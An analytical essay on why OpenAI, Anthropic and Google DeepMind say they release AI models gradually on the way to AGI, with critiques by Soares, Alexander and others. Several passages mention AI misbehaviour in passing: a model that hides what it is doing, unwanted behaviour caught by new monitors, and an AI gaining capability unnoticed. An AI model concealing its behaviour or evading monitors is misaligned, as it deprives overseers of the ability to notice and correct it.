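# Why frontier AI developers say they release gradually on the way to AGI: their published arguments and what these assume

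## What a case for gradual release has to show

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively stronger AI models and using the lessons from each to make the next safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, traces the idea to its hesitation in 2019 over publishing the language model GPT-2. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the strategy was controversial at first and has since become the industry standard. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind have published their own reasons for building ever stronger systems step by step instead of stopping or waiting.

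The documents differ a good deal, but they all claim that society and developers learn more safely from a series of systems than from one that arrives suddenly. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. The company wanted to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which nobody has practised on weaker systems. Altman (2026) argued similarly in *Our principles* that society has to contend with each level of capability in turn, which takes time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, adds the more practical reason that a company may miss an ability in its own model that its users, between them, will probably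 find.

All of this is plausible, but it is a claim about learning, and a company needs to show more than that to justify building the next model.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people, or more so, at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2023 document describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans", while Shah and colleagues plan for a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI also calls the first AGI one point on a continuum, so the more dangerous stretch may come afterwards. That stretch, from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, is usually called takeoff, and it may be slow or fast. OpenAI thought in 2023 that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, but it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the start was slow.

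A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's law on frontier AI sets a fixed threshold. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can serve many uses) with more than 10^26 computing operations. More companies will cross this threshold as computing gets cheaper. Developers' arguments about leads and rivals concern who is ahead, not who has crossed the threshold.

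Internal use is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this stage lasts weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internal use as a key source of both benefits and risks, and says it appears to be ungoverned. Internal use complicates any case for gradual release because the public can adapt only to what reaches it. Patel (2026) adds in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that when progress speeds up, a delay of the same length leaves public models further behind internal ones in ability.

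Compute overhang is unused computing power that could produce a sudden jump in capability once someone applies it. If a government capped the size of training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, developers could train a far larger model than any before it on the day the cap ended. People use this scenario to argue against pausing. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it requires that the restriction end suddenly or that someone evade it, and that progress be able to catch up to roughly where it would have been. The second condition is the doubtful one. *Cruxes for overhang* considers two possibilities: laboratories quickly return to the trend they would have followed without a pause, or progress resumes at its old rate, so that a one-year pause delays progress by one year. The author thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

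The two models imply that opponents of pausing cannot consistently cite both a jump and a lost lead at full strength, because the two dangers assume incompatible pictures of progress. If a laboratory that pauses alone can spring back, its pause risks a jump, but it need not lose its lead. If it cannot spring back, it loses its lead but there is no jump. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* also argues that overhang is a second-order effect of slowing down, and that the starting presumption should be that it does not outweigh the first-order effect, which is more time.

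### Three claims that people run together

Defenders of gradual release often move between three claims without distinguishing them: that AI progress is gradual, that releasing models makes the transition to AGI more gradual, and that developing at the frontier is better than abstaining. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

Whether progress is gradual depends on the technology. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities do not jump sharply relative to the computation, data and research effort that go into them. They deliberately assume nothing about how fast capabilities improve over calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort can grow rapidly, and progress that is smooth per unit of effort will then look sudden.

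Whether gradual release smooths the transition depends on how people and institutions respond. A company chooses when to release a system but has little control over what happens afterward. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of applications, and the spread of those applications through society, each of which has its own speed limits.

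Whether to work at the frontier at all is a question about one company's options. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justifies working there largely by the needs of safety research. It argues that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic concedes that this research could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

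Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as a hypothetical company shows. Suppose it trains a slightly better model every three months and releases each one. The releases attract investors and imitators, and soon five companies are each training a model every month. Progress is still gradual relative to the effort behind it, but release has made the transition steeper. Now suppose instead that a new training method produces a huge leap overnight. Progress is no longer gradual, but the company can soften the leap by giving the model to a hundred testers, then to some businesses, then to everyone. Even if progress is gradual and release does help, the company might do more good a year behind the leaders, where it can study fairly strong models without setting the pace. And if leaps are common and staged release doesn't soften them, someone could still reasonably prefer that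 a careful company reach each leap before a careless one.

Responding to OpenAI's 2023 document, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that wanted to let society adjust would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. The argument for gradual release is a reason not to work in secret and release everything at once, but it doesn't show that full speed is better than the many other ways to proceed. A developer needs a further premise to show that. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists one such premise among the common objections to slowing down,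 which is that faster work now makes later progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than the length of the period. This may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

"Abstaining" is also vague. It can mean never building AGI, pausing for a while, or following behind the leaders, and an objection to one of these may not apply to the others. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If those negotiations failed and China seemed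 determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland's plan therefore also allows frontier development, but under conditions that Amodei does not impose.

### Enough time to correct a mistake

A case for gradual release depends on three assumptions. The first is that there will be enough warning time, which is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point at which it could cause severe harm. The second is that course correction will work, meaning that people will notice a problem, find its cause, fix it and get the fix adopted before severe harm occurs. The third is the competitor assumption, which is whatever the developer assumes about how rivals will act if it speeds up, slows down or stops.

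Correction works only if the warning time is longer than the total time people need to notice a problem, diagnose it, fix it and spread the fix. Speed at one stage does not help much if another stage is slow. The condition must be met separately for each danger, because a company might have years of warning about one kind of misuse and almost none about a model that has learned to hide what it is doing.

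OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a cycle that met the condition. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole course of action instead of single steps. It then replayed some of the old situations, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more, and restored limited access. This is decent evidence that one company can correct one model while few people are using it. It is much weaker evidence about the last stage, since the fix had to reach only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI shared only its account with everyone else, which it hoped would help.

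Noticing a problem may be the weakest stage. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, no usable sign would appear until late, leaving almost no warning time, and quick repair could not make up for that. Writing for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure. Both trends reduce warning time.

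A fix that works on one model can also fail on the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If the next model behaves differently enough, developers have to start diagnosing problems again, with less time available.

Shah and colleagues accept that accelerating research could leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. They propose having AI do more of the safety work so that correction accelerates too. If every stage of correction sped up in proportion, keeping up with capabilities would be no harder than before, but some stages run at human speed. OpenAI lists new regulation and an adapted economy among the things a gradual transition allows, and faster models do not obviously make a legislature faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) instead proposes slowing the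 growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

### What a rival can do to the timing

Suppose a careful company sees a worrying sign in its newest model and slows down. If a rival with a similar model carries on, the rival's pace determines when the danger arrives, so slowing down gives less warning time than it seems to. A company that expects this may not slow down at all.

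Alexander reconstructed a common reply, that a company should keep its lead now so that it can slow down later. A company two years ahead could do so just before dangerous systems appear, when safety researchers would have more relevant models to study. This works only if the lead lasts. Alexander doubted that any lead had lasted, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. The company would also have to use its lead for safety when the time came, even with a lucrative product to sell.

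Rivals can also make correction take longer. A fix protects the public only when every developer whose model shares the dangerous flaw has adopted it. Each must hear about the problem, believe it and accept the drawbacks of fixing it, and a company that keeps its best models internal may not want to explain what went wrong with them. Joint action also faces legal obstacles, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

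Competitors can sometimes make AI development safer. A rival may find a flaw first and publish it, or agree to shared limits. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Developers should therefore state what they assume about competitors each time they argue for gradual release. "Others will build it anyway" and "others will follow a good example" support different policies, and a developer that relies on both should explain which rivals it has in mind for each.

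### Argued, asserted or left open

A developer can argue for an assumption with reasons or evidence, assert it without support, or leave it open by acknowledging that it is unknown. Shah and colleagues argue that AI progress will be approximately continuous, partly on the grounds that large jumps have been rare in other technologies. They leave open whether automated research will, in the long run, help safety work as much as it helps capabilities.

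The grades describe how well each assumption is supported. They don't settle whether it is correct, even when it is well argued or only asserted. Leaving a question open is often honest, but any conclusion that depends on the answer is then open too.

A text can argue for one claim and merely assert a closely related one, so grading takes some care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. The complaint is partly fair. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does give reasons why the risks depend on choices, such as how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Those reasons support the view that good choices reduce the risk, but they don't establish that good choices reduce it enough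 for AI to turn out great.

None of the grades depends on the companies' motives. Releasing models brings in revenue, and critics have noticed that the arguments suit the business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes part of OpenAI's 2026 statement as a justification for its enormous purchases of computing power. Alexander compared the 2023 document to an oil company's promise to act responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat. But a company with a commercial motive can still have a sound argument, so the motive alone doesn't show whether the claims about warning time or rivals are true. It is a reason to check the argument closely and to prefer evidence that the company did not produce.

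A company's motives help predict what it will do next. Patel argues that the incentives are turning against release because preparing a model for the public slows internal research, and the leading company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. If this is right, a developer could stop releasing its best models even if all its earlier arguments for release still held.

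## 2018 to 2022: OpenAI moves from withholding a model to releasing in stages

### The Charter's promise to a rival

OpenAI published its plan for pursuing AGI in its 2018 Charter, two years before it sold its first product. It worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI said it would agree the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

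The promise applies only if OpenAI judges a competitor to be well-intentioned, careful and ahead, and the Charter gives nobody else a part in that judgment. The Charter offers no guidance for a race against a careless rival, or for one in which several careful companies are level. Someone would also have to recognize, perhaps two years early, that AGI is probably coming. OpenAI asserted that there would be this much warning without arguing for it, and in the same document called the timeline to AGI uncertain.

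OpenAI also said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This makes the promise harder to keep, since a company that has to stay at the front helps create the race it fears and would find it hard to admit that someone else has got ahead.

In February 2023, OpenAI still listed the clause among the ways its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Its April 2026 principles left the clause out, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman did not expressly withdraw the promise, but wrote only that he expected periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts". That October, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's (2026) summary of an article in The Information, Altman told staff that OpenAI could not voluntarily give up its competitive position while it waited for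 others to coordinate. A promise to yield is easier to make while AGI is far off, and this one would have mattered more in 2026, but by then Altman was describing a different policy.

The Charter said OpenAI expected to publish less of its research over time because of safety and security concerns, which would also make it more important to share work on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI first held back research for these reasons within a year of the Charter.

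### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei, introduced GPT-2 on February 14. This language model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive and fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

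OpenAI did not yet have a plan for releasing the rest. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release only in May, publishing a family of models gradually so that people could assess each one, discuss what it meant for society and evaluate its effects before the next release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

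OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It had finished the largest model before it published the smallest, so the staged release delayed publication but not development. GPT-2 is therefore a precedent for careful release, but it has little bearing on whether a company should build the next model.

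During the wait, OpenAI lent the unreleased models to outside researchers. By August, as OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up, it had four main partners:

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models.
- A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute explored how terrorists and extremists might misuse GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
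- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after someone had fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on specialized material.

In early results from Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects a person working with the model, not the model alone. OpenAI said in its post releasing the 774-million-parameter version that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

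The November report gave credibility scores out of ten for three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It expected the full weights to help researchers detect GPT-2's output, and the completed staged release to give other developers a test case. Other groups had also released larger models since August.

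### What nine months of waiting produced

The waiting periods produced evidence mostly about what the model could do, and much less about what people did with it. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. This shortfall matters most when machine-written posts are rare. If 10,000 posts in a million come from machines, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human posts would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

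OpenAI had less evidence about misuse. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but had found no case of either. However, anyone who downloaded a smaller version could run it privately, so OpenAI had no usage records to search, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI had also not said which result would stop the release. In August, it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan. By November, the partners had shown that readers found the text convincing and that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI's detector was still not accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI released the largest model anyway. That may well have been the right decision, but without a stopping rule it is hard to know how much the evidence influenced it. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that the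 absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish, but did not mention that others had already released larger models. Altman has since called the original worry misplaced, though people still disagreed in 2025 about what the decision had meant.

Outsiders also objected to how OpenAI chose who saw the model early. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that a few journalists had received access to the full model before the research came out, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose the early testers, because testers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to share unflattering results.

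OpenAI's assumption about rivals had better support. In February, it conceded that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and claimed only that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and both the AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar staged approaches. This restraint lasted six months but ended within nine. I would grade this assumption as argued in a modest form, namely that a company's example can delay its competitors by some months, at least when they have little to gain from going first.

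### GPT-3 and access that a company can withdraw

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. Instead, in June 2020 it launched an application programming interface (API), a service that takes text from customers and returns the model's reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organizations could have run them. And the company could respond to misuse of the API, whereas it could not adjust access to an openly released model that turned out to have harmful applications.

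OpenAI began with a private beta, a trial for selected customers, and reviewed each application before it went live. Reviewers asked who the users would be, how the developer would handle misuse and how open-ended the application was. An application that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject was riskier than one that kept a person in the loop or restricted the length and topic of the output. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, deception, spam and other harmful uses.

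A developer can see how customers use a model through its API and cut them off, but not once it publishes the weights, because people can then copy and alter the model on their own machines. In 2024, OpenAI described how it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models without going through OpenAI. The company didn't release another language model's weights until August 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). In the documentation for the models released that month, OpenAI warned that it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access once they were out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI defended the release partly by saying that rival open models already performed similarly, much as it had pointed to replication in 2019.

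Withdrawing access to a model works only if someone notices the abuse, and it does not undo harm already done. Withdrawal also works only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which recounts the episode, notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

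In 2020, OpenAI based its argument that it could correct mistakes on the design of the service, not yet on experience. It left open how much warning it would have of problems, and conceded that it could not anticipate every consequence. OpenAI did not mention rivals in the launch announcement, which matters because a customer cut off by one company may be able to buy from another.

### The misuse OpenAI had not expected

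OpenAI gained this experience over the next two years. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people roleplaying racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some kinds of misuse and had expected others to be less common.

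As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it could be the greater risk.

OpenAI also found that academic safety tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice. It built its own measures of toxic output and its own classifiers, programs that sort text by content, and used both to improve the data for later models. Iterative deployment is meant to work this way, with problems found in use leading to changes in later models. The company admitted that it had been slower to act where it lacked a clear policy, and that it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively because it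 first thought of the model as an internal research project.

This is good evidence that a company can learn things from use that it would miss in the laboratory. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and a count of the people it caught doesn't show how many it missed. More importantly, the harms were small enough for society to absorb while OpenAI learned. The company learned about spam when spammers sent it, and the same method would find a danger too late if the first sign were a catastrophe. On correction, the 2022 account therefore offers an argument backed by evidence, but only for harms that start small and remain visible. It gives no reason to expect that all serious dangers will start that way.

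OpenAI was encouraged that safety work sometimes helped commercially. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, which OpenAI had originally developed for long-term safety research. But OpenAI conceded that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and make safe, which would reduce immediate profit. It repeated the concern about a race that it had stated in its Charter, but didn't explain what it would do if a competitor skipped the extra work.

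### ChatGPT as a way to gather feedback

In late November 2022, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview, "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It called the release the latest step in its iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful systems. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. OpenAI had refined the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favors the kinds they prefer. The company said this method had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, and that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had shaped the safeguards.

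OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still sometimes gave plausible but false answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. It asked users to report these failures, especially harmful answers that could arise in ordinary use, as well as content filter mistakes and risks it did not yet know about. It also ran a contest offering up to $500 in API credits for feedback. OpenAI planned to apply the lessons to more capable systems.

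About a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days, and it had roughly 100 million users two months after launch. OpenAI had started GPT-3 with a private group of testers, and in its 2022 lessons it had recommended starting small. With ChatGPT, gradual release came to mean releasing a succession of models, each of which might reach a very large public almost at once, rather than slowly widening access to one model. That brought in far more feedback, but a serious flaw would also have reached far more people before OpenAI could fix it.

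OpenAI could still change ChatGPT or shut it down after launch, which it could not do with GPT-2 once it had published that model. But the launch also revealed that a chatbot might attract 100 million people, and OpenAI could not undo that. The launch post bases its argument for correcting problems after release on earlier releases. It assumes that users will report problems in time and does not mention competitors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' intense rivalry.

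## February 2023: OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"

Three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a general argument for releasing models step by step. Altman wrote it and sent drafts to reviewers. The reviewers included Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thought that advancing AI capabilities was harming everyone.

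### Four premises

Much of the post describes hopes and plans, but OpenAI's case for release rests on four premises:

1. A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one.
2. Deploying weaker systems along the way leaves fewer situations in which people have only one chance to get things right.
3. Experts have mostly predicted AI badly, so developers learn more from feedback than from planning in a vacuum.
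4. More use of AI generally does good.

OpenAI concluded that it should deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience in operating them.

OpenAI expected powerful AI to speed up progress throughout the world, so it preferred that people adjust gradually. That preference is hard to dispute. Soares doubted that OpenAI could make the transition gradual, but he didn't argue for a sudden one.

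OpenAI gave less support for its claim about having only one chance. It observed that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, which is a good reason to test ideas on real systems. But lessons from a weak system may not apply to a strong one, so people could still get only one chance with the strong one. Altman wrote in the draft that deployment would avoid this situation. Soares objected, and in the published version Altman claimed only that deployment would "minimize" such cases.

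To show that predictions can fail, OpenAI cited two of its own mistakes in a note to the post. It had not expected scaling (building larger models and training them with more data and computing power) to matter as much as it did, and it had once believed it should release everything, which it now thought was wrong. These are fair examples, but they count against confident forecasts in general, including OpenAI's forecast that more use of AI will do good. A company can also get feedback without a public release, by lending a model to researchers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by studying the inner workings of models it already has.

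OpenAI mostly asserted that more use of AI does good. It listed benefits it expected from wide access, such as better research and less concentrated power, but didn't weigh them against misuse. Altman went further in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) later published. He wrote that he trusted humanity and thought the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", but he also gave no estimate of either.

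The four premises don't settle how fast to go. OpenAI put its argument about timing in another note.

### Why an early AGI might mean a slower takeoff

AGI might arrive soon or late, and takeoff might be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. They believed an early arrival would make coordination easier and would also slow takeoff by leaving less compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

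As an invented example, suppose that running one AI researcher takes 1,000 chips. If somebody discovers in 2030 how to build one, and the world has a million suitable chips, at most 1,000 copies can start work. If the discovery comes in 2035, when the world has ten million, up to 10,000 copies can. After the earlier discovery, the number of copies can grow further only as factories make more chips, which gives people time to learn.

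*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by Hadshar and Lintz, sets out the case for this view at greater length. They wrote it because OpenAI was a leading developer and its strategy assumed that this path was the safest, so the world was likely to take it whether or not OpenAI was right.

An early AGI reduces the overhang if better ideas bring it forward, but not if more hardware does. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 because developers spent the 2020s buying chips, and the world already has ten million of them. Takeoff then starts with 10,000 copies, as in the 2035 case, but everyone has had five fewer years to prepare.

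It is also unclear whether overhang was low in 2023. Developers were still spending much less on computing than they could have raised, so after a breakthrough they could have quickly bought or rented far more. OpenAI didn't say whether overhang meant the stock of existing chips, which grows each year, or the gap between what developers use and what they could use, which shrinks as they spend more.

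The argument became harder to defend in February 2024, when Altman was reported to be seeking up to $7 trillion to build more chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely objected that, by Altman's own reasoning a year earlier, a larger supply of computing power makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. Altman did not address this objection when he told his critics that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletters about why OpenAI would fail, as reported in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024).

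A better answer is that chips in constant use are not an overhang. If every new chip is used immediately, developers see what each increase in computing does and can react before the next. This is reasonable as long as algorithms improve smoothly. But a company that discovers a much better algorithm can move chips from its customers to the new model, so chips in use are almost as available to it as idle ones.

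Other researchers dispute OpenAI's claim that takeoff would be slower if AGI arrived early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated only by the end of 2045. Takeoff would then probably be slower than after an early arrival. AI would probably have been part of the economy for a while, and safety researchers would have had 20 more years to prepare. However, Forethought also thinks China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead by then, which gives some support to OpenAI's view that coordination is easier early, when there are fewer serious contenders.

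The evidence on pauses is also mixed. AI Impacts describes how AI progress builds momentum by attracting talented people, generating data and making the field more exciting, so a developer that slows down loses some of that momentum and is less likely to recover the lost ground. A counterargument on the AI Impacts blog is that AI may be unusual. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up during a pause in that research. AI progress may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

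OpenAI's mechanism is therefore possible, and the company did argue for it, though only in one sentence. But by this argument, developers should look for better algorithms without trying to change the supply of chips, and no leading developer has done this.

### Warning, correction and rivals

OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly because AGI might accelerate its own development. This is compatible with its hope for gradual change, because change can be gradual and still fast. In an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander observed that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, since points a millimeter apart are at nearly the same height, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being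 able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Four years is not long for the kinds of adaptation OpenAI had in mind. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general took more than a year to review a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. Early releases give institutions practice, but mostly while the stakes are low and the pace is manageable. OpenAI argued that this practice is valuable, but it didn't say how long the last stretch would take or explain how early practice would be enough for it.

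OpenAI promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. Its examples of harm were helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. It did not name a measurement, a threshold or a person who would decide. Soares had called the draft of this passage too vague to understand and asked Altman to spell it out. Altman added only the words "around continuous deployment". If anything, this narrowed the promise, because a company can change how it deploys models and still train stronger ones at the same speed.

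The lack of a trigger matters because a race doesn't begin on a particular day, so a company with no agreed way to measure one can always decide that the balance has not shifted yet. OpenAI acknowledged this gap when it wrote that the world would need public standards for when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one. The assumption about correction therefore remains open.

OpenAI also thought that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate and slow down at critical junctures. Even if they had solved the technical problems, they might have to do this to give society time to adapt. But OpenAI didn't say who would call for the slowdown, how developers would recognize a critical juncture, or how they would check on one another. It did remark in a note that AGI seemed to require huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was working on it. That would help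 with checking, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to stop. OpenAI also feared that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could cause grievous harm. A developer with this fear will find it hard to slow down without knowing what such a regime is doing. In 2026 OpenAI backed a slower pace, but its 2023 post had no plan for achieving one.

### Soares's comments on the draft

Soares later published his comments alongside the final text and added blunter versions because he suspected he had made the disagreements sound minor. He expected the technology itself to bring a sharp change, whatever release schedule a company chose. He thought people would still have only one chance with a strong system, even after practicing with weak ones. To him, the argument for gradual release looked like a rationalization for the enjoyable work of advancing capabilities.

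Soares also challenged the claim that wide access is good. He thought early AGI would probably let whoever controlled it overpower the rest of the world, so he compared equal access to "a nuclear bomb in every household". He wanted everyone to share the benefits, and to share access once the most dangerous period had passed. OpenAI hoped to use AI to help with alignment research, but Soares thought this basically fails unless the early systems are already very well aligned.

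Soares proposed learning more from existing models instead. Researchers could study how they work inside, and he thought there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on even if capabilities progress stopped immediately. Altman's draft had defended working on safety and capabilities together. After Soares complained that capabilities were far ahead, OpenAI added a sentence to the published version saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, but gave no way to measure it.

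Soares said his comments were not meant to argue that the sharp change would happen. They therefore show a weakness in OpenAI's case to readers who already expect such a change, but give other readers little reason to expect one.

OpenAI's best answer is that abstaining also has drawbacks. A company that stays out of the field cannot study the strongest models, and OpenAI reported that its best safety work had come from its most capable ones. The company also loses influence over how the leading developers test and release their systems. This is a good answer to someone who wants careful people to avoid the field altogether. It works less well against Soares's proposal, because researchers who still have years of work to do on existing models would miss little by pausing. A company that paused alone would still lose influence. Soares had some influence as an outsider, but by his own account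 he changed Altman's wording and none of the beliefs that mattered.

He did praise parts of the post, namely the Charter's promise to assist a rival, the limit on profits and the commitment to treat the risks as existential, but he doubted that OpenAI would do what it said.

### Alexander on spending time now to gain time later

Alexander argued, without assuming a jump, that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the research and investment behind them bring dangerous systems closer. In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2031, which cut the expected time left for alignment research from about twenty years to eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but he blamed OpenAI for part of the change.

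He then tried to construct the argument OpenAI might have in mind. Besides building a lead and spending it later, he offered two possibilities. In the first, developers would want a long interval between AI slightly smarter than people and far more intelligent AI, because the earlier AI would be useful to study and might even help with alignment. Intensive research now would use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so further progress would have to wait for computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. If developers left those improvements undiscovered, an AI could find them itself and suddenly become much more capable without anyone noticing. This argument also assumes that chips stay scarce, so it conflicts with Altman's chip plans as much as OpenAI's own version does.

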